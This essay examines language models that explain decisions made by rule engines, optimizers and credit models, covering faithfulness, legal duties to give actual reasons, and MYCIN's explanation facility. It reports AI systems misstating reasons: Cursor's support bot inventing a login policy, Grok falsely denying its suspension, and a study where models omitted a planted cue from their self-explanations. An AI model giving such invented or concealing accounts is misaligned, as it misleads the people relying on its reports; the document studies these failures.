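# Language models that explain decisions made by other components of a system

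## The parts of a hybrid system and what makes an explanation faithful

Many organisations let software make routine decisions. A bank scores loan applications with a statistical model, a university builds degree plans with an optimizer, and a welfare office applies its regulations with a rule engine. These programs output a number, a schedule or a list of rule identifiers, which few of the people concerned can understand. Some designers therefore add a language model to explain the decision to users in ordinary sentences. The language model describes what another program did, using whatever material the designers give it, and its text can be fluent but false.

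### From the inputs to the reader

In a hybrid system, the *decision component* makes a decision from *inputs*, such as an applicant's income or a list of shifts to fill. The system keeps some *record* of how it reached the decision, such as the inputs, the software version, the rules that fired, the solver's output, and the scores. Engineers often add *derived evidence*, an analysis they compute after the decision to describe it, such as a signed number for how much each input raised or lowered a score. The *narrator*, a language model, receives some of this material and writes the *narration*, the explanation given to the *reader*.

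Decision components include rule engines, optimizers and predictive models. A rule engine applies explicit if-then rules to facts and derives what follows. An optimizer searches for the best solution that satisfies a set of constraints. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) set out to explain an optimizer that assigns university courses to semesters. It brings a student as close as possible to the skills a chosen job requires without breaking the rules on credits and prerequisites. A predictive model uses patterns in past cases to assign a score or a label to a new one, such as the probability that a borrower will default.

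One system can contain all of these. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes a telecommunications network that must keep delay below 25 milliseconds. A predictive model forecasts the delay over the next twenty minutes or so. If it predicts a violation, a rule-based component looks for the cause, perhaps a congested router port. A constraint solver then looks for another route, and a planner works out the steps of the change. An engineer who asks "why?" needs a different explanation at each stage: the measurements that contributed most to the forecast, the facts and rules that establish the cause, or the constraints that cannot all hold at once. A language model that gives the same kind of explanation at every stage will get some of them wrong.

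Designers usually add a narrator because users find the decision component's output hard to understand. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, give the example of a clerk who asks "can we pay this invoice?" The rule engine can answer, but only in queries and proof trees. Optimizers' output can also be hard to read. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (2025), a supply-chain case study, adds a language model because business users struggle to interpret the solver's results and people in different roles want them presented differently. Another reason is that people prefer written explanations to raw tables of attributions, according to studies reviewed in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk. The paper concludes that a wrong narrative therefore does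 more damage than a wrong table.

Handschuh and colleagues recommend fixed templates instead of a language model when designers know the audience and the wording in advance. Fixed templates cannot add made-up information.

Language models can be less accurate than conventional components when they make the decision themselves. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested this on 260 simulated incidents from industrial monitoring, in which a sensor reading departs from its expected value and the system must decide whether the process changed, the instrument failed or the data was corrupted in transit. Conventional detectors were right in 90 percent of incidents, while four language models that received the detectors' evidence without the verdict were right in 47 to 59 percent. These were small models running on a single graphics card,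 so the gap probably overstates the weakness of current systems. On an easy review of five documents, Handschuh and colleagues found that a language model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost less than the hybrid. Accountability is a more durable reason to keep the decision separate from the language model. A rule engine leaves a proof that an auditor can inspect, and a team can test a change to its rules before the change takes effect.

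### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for judging explanations come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. In a hybrid system, a narration is *faithful* if its statements match how the decision component reached its decision, and *plausible* if it sounds reasonable to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

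Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with a system very close to a narrator, a separate "generator" trained on human-written explanations to explain another model's decision in text. This training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, but nothing in it ties the text to the decision, so it favors plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. Narrators today mostly work from a prompt that contains part of the record, which is a real improvement, but the link between the text and the decision is still loose. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that text generated directly from attribution values can stay coherent while its connection to those values weakens.

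The main danger is a narration that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because an explanation can be convincing even when the model is wrong or the explanation is false.

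Two of their guidelines matter for what follows. The first is that evaluators should not score faithfulness against the correct answer, because a faithful account of a mistaken decision describes the mistake. The second is that they should not ask people whether an explanation seems faithful, because anyone who knew the model's process well enough to tell would not need the explanation. The second guideline applies much less strictly to a hybrid system that keeps a good record of its decisions, because a reviewer can compare the narration with the list of fired rules instead of relying on how the text sounds.

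Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Every explanation leaves out some information about the process it describes, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluators should ask whether it is faithful enough for its use. How much is lost depends on the decision component. If three rules fired, a narration can report all of them, but it can hardly convey the joint effect of four hundred inputs to a credit model. Omissions can mislead even when every statement in the narration is true. If two rules each ruled out an applicant and the narration mentions only one, the reader will conclude that fixing that one problem would reverse the decision.

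### Whether the decision was right, and whether the reader is better off

A narration is faithful if it accurately describes how the decision was made. Whether the decision was right and whether the text helped anyone are separate questions, though people often confuse the three. An invented example shows how they differ.

A council's rule engine handles applications for a rent subsidy. It first checks whether the applicant's savings exceed 10,000 euros, then whether their monthly income exceeds 2,000, and it stops at the first limit exceeded. Ana has savings of 14,000 euros and a monthly income of 2,300, so the engine refuses her at the savings check. The narration gives that reason, and Ana sensibly decides not to appeal.

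Suppose instead that the council raised the limits last month to 15,000 and 2,500 and nobody updated the engine. The refusal is then wrong, but the narration is still faithful because it cites the reason the engine used, savings above 10,000. It is also useful because it lets Ana recognise the old figure and win her appeal.

Or suppose that the limits are current but the narrator writes that her income was too high. The refusal is right and the narration is unfaithful, since the engine never reached the income check. Ana comes to no harm by it, because her income really is over the limit and she is correct not to appeal. (She will be less lucky if her income drops next year and she applies again with the same savings.)

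Finally, suppose the narration is only "asset test AT-2 returned true". The decision is right and the text is faithful, but Ana can't understand the text, so she spends a month on a hopeless appeal.

An explanation can be faithful even when the decision it explains is wrong. In 26 of Klymenko's incidents the detectors decided wrongly, and every narration that passed the system's automatic checks stated the cause the detectors had chosen, as a faithful narration should. Klymenko also read 50 of the accepted texts against the evidence and judged 46 of them faithful. Most of the failures described a growth in sensor noise as a constant bias. He did not rate whether the texts were useful to operators. He was the only rater and had built the system, so the figure of 46 is only a first indication.

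An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but they would learn nothing true about how the system works.

### Why another program's decision is easier to check than a model's own

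Much of the research on faithfulness concerns a different situation, in which a language model explains its own answer and nobody can read the true process behind it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) put a sentence before multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded in favour of a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points compared with the same questions without the sentence. When he then asked the models for their reasons, three of the four he tested attributed the answer to the expert's opinion in at most 1.8 percent of items, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

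The experimenter knew the cause, but it almost never appeared in the explanations. This does not show what happened inside the model, which might have used the cue while writing an explanation without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh looked for signs of that in the models' internal activations. In the most promising case, he found a direction from which he could recover the cue almost perfectly, and altering it produced the largest effect in the study. But a direction he fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of it had nothing to do with the cue. One result in the fourth model passed its control, but he could not remove a confound, and he leaves the question open.

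Engineers don't need to rely on indirect evidence to find out why a rule engine made a decision. The engine can log which rules fired, and an engineer can change one input and run it again.

Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness tests suit self-explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the existing tests do not. Their main objection is nondeterminism, meaning that a model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs on the same input. If a tester alters the input and the answer changes, a single run can't show whether the alteration or chance caused the change. They add that a stray comma can change a model's answer, and that a model may keep its answer after the tester deletes the supposedly decisive words, because it draws on what it learned in training.

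Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend self-explanations by testing whether they help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. Across 18 models, the explanations removed a net 11 to 37 percent of the observer's prediction errors. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led every observer in the test to the wrong prediction. The study also ran two of the models many times to measure the effect of chance. If randomness were the only obstacle, explanations could have removed 78 percent of the errors for one model and 91 percent for the other, but the real ones removed about 35 percent for each. Randomness accounts for roughly a third of the shortfall for the first model and a seventh for the second. Herrewijnen and colleagues are right that a single run proves little, but repeated runs can address much of that problem.

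No number of runs provides a ground truth for faithfulness. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that without knowledge of a model's underlying reasoning, every measure of the faithfulness of its written reasoning is a proxy. These proxies capture different things, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that researchers should not treat them as interchangeable.

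Nondeterminism is much less of a problem with a typical decision component. A rule engine given the same facts and rules will normally derive the same conclusion. Gurobi, which makes a widely used optimizer, states that the same inputs on the same computer and software version always give the same solution by the same path. However, reordering the constraints can change Gurobi's result, and so can a time limit, because the solver gets further on an idle machine than on a busy one. IBM gives a similar warning about time limits for its optimizer, CPLEX, and adds that a different type of computer can lead to a different solution when several are equally good. A re-run therefore needs the version, settings and machine from the record. If two schedules were equally good, it would also be unfaithful to explain that the optimizer returned one because it was better.

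The other objections also weaken, though not equally. Punctuation in a prompt does not affect a rule engine. Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that asking a language model to explain itself can change its answer. That cannot happen when the decision is final before the language model starts explaining it. But a predictive model can still behave strangely on an artificial input unlike its training data, so tests that alter its inputs still need care.

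The narrator is a language model, so its output can vary even when its input doesn't. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this can happen even at the setting that always picks the likeliest next word, because a server may process a request alongside different requests each time, and the grouping can shift the arithmetic enough to change the output. The same decision can therefore receive two different narrations, one faithful and the other not. A check has to apply to the text the reader received, which is a good reason to store it. The system that Handschuh and colleagues describe keeps every model answer with its date, model and messages.

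The narrator also lacks one advantage that a self-explaining model seems to have. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer, predictions became slightly worse, by 1.7 to 4.3 points on their scale. The outside models' explanations still removed 28 to 33 percent of the errors. An outside model can evidently guess much from the input, the answer and general knowledge of what such decisions usually depend on. A narrator with little record of the decision must guess in the same way, and its guesses will tend to fail when the decision rested on something unusual, which is when a reader most needs the explanation.

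A decision that can be logged and re-run may still be unreadable. The full log of a neural network is a very long list of multiplications, and an optimizer's search may run through millions of steps that no one would accept as a reason. For these components, the narrator works mainly from derived evidence, which is a simplification. Faithfulness can then fail between the process and the derived evidence, or between the derived evidence and the text. For example, a narration that repeats an attribution table perfectly also repeats any errors in it.

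### What can go wrong

The most obvious risk is that the text is unfaithful. Lera-Leri and colleagues warn that a language model asked directly about an optimizer's solution may wrongly describe the user's preferred alternative as impossible. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that a credit-risk system failed a minimal faithfulness check even though it was built along the lines the literature recommends.

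The narration can also be overconfident when the decision component's output is uncertain. In one of Klymenko's incidents, the detectors returned "undetermined", but the narration described the incident as a sensor issue.

Even a faithful explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was incorrect, and they connect this with automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it. The models in those experiments were explaining their own answers, but the mechanism does not depend on who made the decision. Ana caught the council's mistake because she knew the new savings limit. A clerk who did not know the limit would have read the same accurate sentence and thought the refusal was justified.

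## What the language model is given to work from

A language model can write a fluent reason for a decision even when it has no information about that decision. How reliable the explanation is therefore depends in large part on what designers put in the prompt. They can give the model nothing about the decision, the inputs and outcome alone, derived evidence, or the full record.

### Four degrees of access

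Ana's rent subsidy, the invented case from the previous section, shows what each degree of access allows. The rule engine refused her because her savings of 14,000 euros exceeded the limit of 10,000. Her income was also too high, but the engine never checked it.

| What the narrator receives | What it can state from that material | What it must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the decision | How such subsidies usually work, or what the council's published policy is | Whether the engine refused Ana at all, and why |
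| The inputs and the outcome | Ana's savings and income, and the refusal | Which figure led to the refusal |
| Derived evidence (here, re-runs with altered inputs) | Lower savings alone would not have changed the result, nor would a lower income alone, but both together would | That the engine checked savings first and never looked at her income |
| The full record | The savings rule fired, with this limit, in this version of the software, and the engine then stopped | Whether the limit was up to date, whether the savings figure was correct, and why the council has a limit |

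A prompt can contain a lot of text but nothing about the decision the narrator has to explain. If designers give the narrator the council's whole handbook, it can list every ground for refusal, but it can't tell from the handbook which one applied to Ana.

An explanation written from the inputs and outcome is more deceptive, because it will contain true details. "Your monthly income of 2,300 euros is above the limit" gives the right figure and would persuade most readers, including Ana. A language model that also has the limits can work out that both her figures exceed them, but it still has to guess which one the engine acted on. If a predictive model made the decision, there are no limits to compare the figures against.

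Derived evidence and the full record support different statements, so neither can replace the other. From the record alone, a narrator can tell Ana that she failed the savings check. She might then spend 5,000 euros on a new roof, apply again, and fail the income check. The re-runs would have shown that a new roof was not enough, but not which check she failed the first time. With both, a narrator can explain the rejection and advise her on what to change.

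For a rule engine, the full record of a decision is often short enough to put in a prompt, and the explanation facilities of early expert systems already worked directly from that record. For an optimizer or a large predictive model, the language model usually has to work from derived evidence instead. Readers cannot tell from the explanation which of the two the language model was given.

### Cursor and Grok

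In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched between computers. Some wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", which said the logouts were expected behaviour under a new login policy. The technology site eWeek quotes the email's justification as "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was a language model and the policy did not exist.

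The company's statements point to a software fault as the cause of the logouts. Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote on Reddit that Cursor had no such policy and that customers were free to use several machines. He added that Anysphere had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether the change had caused the problem. According to a report by The Register, which Slashdot excerpted in *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the logouts appear to have come from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It created unwanted sessions on slow connections, and the company had fixed it by the time of the report. Truell's quoted posts raise the possibility that the security change introduced the fault but do not confirm it.

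A bug logged these customers out; nobody at Anysphere had decided to do it. When they asked why, the bot attributed the logouts to a policy limiting the number of devices. That was a reasonable guess, because many subscription services have such limits, but the policy can't have been in any documents the bot had. Customers who believed the email had no reason to report a fault, and Goldman describes users cancelling their subscriptions. Truell said that the company now labels AI-written support emails. The labels give readers a reason to be careful, but they don't give the bot any more information about what happened to a customer's session.

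A messier example came four months later from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. X briefly suspended Grok's account on August 11, 2025, and users asked it why when it returned. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM collected several of the replies. In one, Grok attributed the suspension to its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In another, it gave a broader explanation, citing content that X had flagged under its rules on hateful conduct. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, quotes a third reply in which Grok claimed that it "was never suspended" and that a screenshot of the suspension notice was fake.

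The denial was false, since users had seen the notice and Musk acknowledged the suspension. The other replies are harder to judge because the cause never became clear. *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (Dawn, 2025) reported that nobody had given an official explanation, but Gizmodo reported that X had vaguely cited "inappropriate posts". Musk called the episode a "dumb error" and said that even Grok did not know the reason, according to *Why Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X* (Amin, 2025).

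The platform suspended the account, and unless someone gives the chatbot the platform's record, it knows no more about the decision than any user does. Musk's remark is useful because people could easily assume that a chatbot has inside knowledge of what happens to its own account. Grok's contradictions at least warned readers, whereas Cursor's customers received a single confident email that gave no sign the writer was guessing.

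### Explaining a move from the board alone

Some researchers have deliberately built narrators that work from the inputs and outcome. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network trained to explain the moves of a program playing *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The researchers wanted explanations that sounded as if a human had made the move.

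Researchers first recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played a game, which gave 225 moves, each paired with a spoken reason. From these they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that could produce similar sentences for any situation in the game. They then trained a neural network to translate a description of the situation into one of these sentences. The description contained the board before the move, the move itself, and the board afterwards. It did not contain the values a game-playing program uses to rank its possible moves, so the network had no access to the reason for the choice.

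Ehsan and colleagues wrote that their rationalizations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process" but should still give some insight into what the program is doing. They claimed that the rationalizations would be quick to produce, easy for non-experts to follow, and satisfying to people. They suggested adding other kinds of explanation where users need a deeper or more accurate account.

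On three versions of the game board, the network's sentence matched the expected rule of the grammar in 69 to 80 percent of test cases. Always choosing the most common rule would have scored 17 to 20 percent. These scores measure whether the network produced the kind of sentence a human player would have said in that situation, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness as defined in the previous section.

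The team then asked 53 adults to rank three robots that behaved identically and differed only in how they commented on their moves. The robot that gave human-sounding reasons came first most often, the one that only announced each move tended to come second, and the one that displayed numerical utility values tended to come last. Those values were the closest thing in the experiment to the basis of a program's choice. But bare numbers mean little to a layperson, and none of the robots put the real basis into words, so the ranking doesn't show that people prefer invention to truth. One participant felt able to "get into" the first robot's mind, an impression that text of this kind cannot justify.

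*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), a later study by the same group, dropped the grammar and trained the model directly on human commentary, using more than 2,000 explained moves from 60 players. It also compared two versions of the model. One received only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog, which is about as much as a learning program needs to play the game well, and the other received the whole board. For a move to the right, the first version's explanation mentioned cars to the left and in front, while the second's mentioned being "more centered" and having more time to react to a car from either side.

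When 65 people compared the two styles, 48 said the wide version gave them more confidence in the program, against 15 for the narrow one. They also preferred the wide version, by 46 to 17, for explaining a mistake. One participant expected to learn which steps had led to the error and then "fix a problem within that reasoning". Giving the language model more context makes its explanations richer, but they can become less faithful if the decision component did not have that context. For example, if the program has access only to the squares around it, a language model with a wider view can cite a distant log that played no part in the move. Someone trying to fix the program would then look for a fault in planning that it never did.

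Ehsan and colleagues again wrote that their rationales do not necessarily reveal the true decision process, but said that the text still provides insight into why the program acted. The study can't support the second claim, because the moves that participants watched came from human players, so there was no program's decision for the text to explain. A network trained on human players' commentary might even produce accurate explanations of a human player's move. The preference for the wide version is also a little hard to interpret, because the researchers added random noise only to that version's training data.

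These were small networks trained for one game, and current language models write far better. But a current model that receives only a loan application and the word "refused" has no more access to the reason for the decision than those networks had.

### The legal duty to give the actual reasons

The law often requires lenders and public bodies to explain their decisions, and they generally have to give the reasons behind the decision they actually made. The three duties below apply no matter who or what writes the explanation. An organisation may use a language model to write it but remains responsible for the content.

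In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 27, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated credit assessment. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this rating, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score showing very good credit standing.

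The Viennese court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the assessment that led to the refusal of her contract had rated her as not creditworthy. She had apparently been given a tidy account of a different calculation from the one behind the refusal. No language model was involved, but language models that explain decisions can make the same mistake.

The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. If the Viennese court established that the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached the one actually used. A language model with no access to the decision, or with only the inputs and the outcome, cannot reliably produce such an explanation. Its explanation might happen to be correct, but the organisation would have no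 grounds for telling the customer so.

Handing over the full record doesn't satisfy the judgment either. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the court ruled out both a bare mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step. It suggested that the Viennese court might accept a statement of how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is derived evidence, like Ana's re-runs, so a well-made counterfactual may be enough. The court asked that people be able to understand which of their data the system used. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it is not binding.

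The Viennese court had also asked whether the customer must be able to verify what the company told her. Its expert thought she must, and wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to each of her details, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt these requirements. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A customer may therefore have to rely on an official to compare the explanation with the company's records, so the company needs to have kept them.

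This right covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the EU AI Act extends to decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. Someone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover what part the system played in reaching the decision, along with the decision's main elements. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right. In many of these cases a person makes the final decision, so even a complete software record can show that a system scored an applicant at 40 without showing why the official agreed.

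Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but its status in December 2026 is unclear. White & Case report in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postpones the obligations in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so on this description its starting date has not moved. But the postponed part includes the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and it is doubtful how far anyone can rely on the right in Article 86 before those rules apply.

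American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the reasons or tell the applicant they can request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

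The official interpretation of Regulation B resembles the European judgment in requiring reasons that accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. A language model guessing from the application would probably leave out the car and mention income. Regulation B also comes with sample forms that list common reasons, with a warning that ticking the "closest identifiable factor" is not enough when the real one is missing from the list. That warning would apply equally well to a language model that picks the reason that sounds most likely.

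For scoring systems, the interpretation lets lenders derive reasons after the decision. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Both methods are lawful, but they can produce different lists for the same refusal, so a narration should not present its list as the only possible account of the score. Lenders also need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can just read "length of residence". A narrator that expands this into a full sentence has to add whether the time at one address was too short or too long, which the notice does not state.

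### When another organisation holds the record

The phone company in the Austrian case refused the customer based on a credit score that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated. If the phone company had put a language model on its website to explain refusals, the model could have reported little more than that the credit check was unfavourable, because Dun & Bradstreet held the inputs, the weights and the formula.

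The Court of Justice had dealt with this division in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it relies heavily on it. One reason was that if only the final refusal counted, a customer would have to ask the business for an explanation, and the business generally would not have the information. The ruling lets customers ask the agency, which has that information.

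Article 86 places the duty on the organisation that uses the AI system, often a bank or an employer that bought it from a supplier. Other parts of the AI Act should help that organisation get what it needs. Suppliers must design high-risk systems to log events automatically and must provide instructions that help users interpret the output. Users must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". These requirements on logs and instructions are all in the sections of chapter III that the AI Omnibus postponed. Until December 2027, an organisation will mostly have to rely on its contract with the supplier to get the record, including whatever it needs to verify an explanation later.

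In the United States, the duty stays with the lender even when it buys the score from another company. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit report to tell the applicant that the reporting agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. The lender usually gets these factors from the company that produced the score and can pass them to a narrator as derived evidence, but neither the lender nor the narrator has the scoring model needed to check whether the list is correct.

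## Explaining a rule engine's decision

A language model can get the explanation wrong even when it has the rule engine's full record, because the record omits some things readers want to know and because the logic of a refusal is easy to misstate in ordinary sentences.

### What a trace contains

When the facts of a case satisfy a rule's conditions, the rule fires, and its conclusion becomes a new fact that other rules can use. Some engines work forwards from the facts until nothing more follows. Others work backwards from a question, looking for rules that could answer it and then for the facts those rules need. Both kinds can keep a log of their steps, called a trace.

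Take an invented benefit that requires five years' residence and an income under 20,000 euros. The office refuses anyone with savings above 16,000. Tomas has lived in the country for six years, earns 18,000 and has savings of 17,500. The engine refuses him and leaves this trace:

| Step | What the engine did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compared six years' residence with the minimum of five | Condition met |
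| 2 | Compared an income of 18,000 with the limit of 20,000 | Condition met |
| 3 | Applied the entitlement rule | Fired: entitled |
| 4 | Compared savings of 17,500 with the limit of 16,000 | Exclusion rule fired: not entitled |
| 5 | Applied the priority rule: exclusion overrides entitlement | Refused |

Tomas met both requirements, but an exception then took the benefit away. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a similar structure in computer models of legal precedent, where one rule favours each side and a priority rule settles the conflict. If designers give the narrator only a list of the rules that fired, the list will show one rule for Tomas and one against him, but not why the second prevailed, so any reason the narrator gives would be a guess.

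A good trace also covers the rules that did not fire. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infectious diseases, kept a "history tree" for this purpose. For each question MYCIN tried to settle, the tree listed the rules tried, whether each had succeeded, and which condition had caused any failure. MYCIN could also report that it had never tried a rule because one of the rule's conditions was already known to be false.

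Failed rules matter most when there are several ways to qualify. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an eligibility engine that puts alternative legal routes into groups and requires an applicant to satisfy one rule in every group. To explain a refusal, a narrator has to show that every route in at least one group failed, which it can't do from the successful rules alone.

### MYCIN and the purpose of a rule

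MYCIN asked doctors a series of questions about a patient, and a doctor could reply to any of them by typing WHY. If the question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, for example, WHY displayed the rule MYCIN was trying to apply. The display separated the conditions already established from the one still open, and gave the conclusion that would follow. A second WHY showed what that conclusion would be used for. Typing HOW followed by a number showed how MYCIN had established a condition, sometimes with the answer "You said so".

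The program produced its explanations without a language model. The rules used a set of about 60 building blocks, each with a stored English template, so the program could translate any rule by filling in the blanks. To explain why it had rejected a diagnosis, it looked up every rule that could have led to that diagnosis and reported what had prevented each one from applying.

Clancey later tried to use these explanations to teach medical students and found that they conveyed surprisingly little. His best-known example, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could display the rule but had no information about bones or teeth, because it could apply the rule correctly without any.

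Some features of MYCIN's rules had no medical purpose. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before considering whether they were an alcoholic, only to avoid asking an unlikely question. MYCIN also tried rules in numerical order, which depended on when someone had entered them. If a doctor had asked why it considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer would have been that the alcoholism rule had a lower number, but a language model could easily have given a clinical reason instead.

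Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same gap in a program that calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug. When medical students and fellows tried it, one asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could list its steps but could not give the medical reason. Swartout compared this to following a cake recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder.

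XPLAIN was a system that wrote a digitalis dosing program from a model of the relevant medicine and recorded the principle behind each step. When a user asked why the program wanted the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could explain that low potassium and high doses of digitalis can both lead to the same dangerous heart rhythm. If people write the rules by hand, the engine has no such record unless they add the reasons.

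When a rule engine's trace doesn't include the reason for a rule, a language model can supply one from general knowledge. It will probably be right about a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, since the drug's effect on teeth is well documented. The reason for a savings limit in a local benefit is harder to infer. Legislators may have wanted to target poorer applicants, control costs or match a figure in another law, and the trace doesn't show which.

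A wrong explanation for a rule can stay in use for a long time if the rule works. Clancey notes that medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining that bacteria eat the glucose. Researchers have discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember a useful rule.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey no longer thought that a written justification could prove a rule correct. He called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret a rule later and improve it. They are still worth storing for that purpose, and a narrator can then quote the stored reason and its source. Where no reason is stored, the narrator can say so.

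### How a narration can misstate the trace

Suppose the narrator writes to Tomas, "Your income and savings are too high." His savings are too high, but his income is 2,000 euros below the limit. Tomas might cut his working hours, give up 3,000 euros a year, apply again and be refused again, when he only needed to have 1,500 euros less in savings. If he reduces both, he will get the benefit but may never find out that he didn't need to cut his hours.

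A language model could plausibly write this sentence because the engine's income check appears in the trace and high income is a common reason for refusing benefits. The trace may also be ambiguous. A line such as "income_limit: true" could mean that Tomas met the limit or exceeded it. Swartout warned that explanations generated from a program's code depend heavily on whether its variable names mean anything to the user, and the same applies to a language model narrating a trace.

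An explanation of an approval should cover all the requirements, but an explanation of a refusal should cite only those that the applicant failed. This follows from the standard rule for "and" statements, used in *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning in language models. Every part must be true for the statement to be true, so any false part is enough to explain why it is false. A language model that lists everything the engine checked will therefore explain approvals correctly but many refusals incorrectly.

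Other mistakes would send Tomas in different directions:

| Error | What the narrator writes | What Tomas might do |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a rule that did not fire | "You have not lived here long enough." | Spend weeks collecting proof of residence |
| Dropping an exception | "Anyone with five years' residence and an income under 20,000 qualifies." | Appeal, because he meets both requirements |
| Turning "and" into "or" | "You need five years' residence or an income under 20,000." | Tell his sister, who arrived last year, to apply |
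| Inventing a purpose | "The limit exists because people with savings can support themselves." | Argue that he has set the money aside for his daughter's studies |

The invented purpose may be the hardest to spot, because the limit is real and the sentence sounds sensible. But the rule makes no exception for money that Tomas has set aside, so his argument will fail.

Language models often omit exceptions and other grounds when they apply rules themselves. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two answers correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the loss was not covered. Across six models, 25 to 77 percent of correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent grounds, with an average of 40 percent.

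This measure is strict because an answer can count as incomplete even if the grounds it gives are enough to justify the decision. The figures show how often a model can reach the right decision without properly accounting for it, but they don't measure how often a narrator with a trace would make such mistakes, because these models had no trace to work from.

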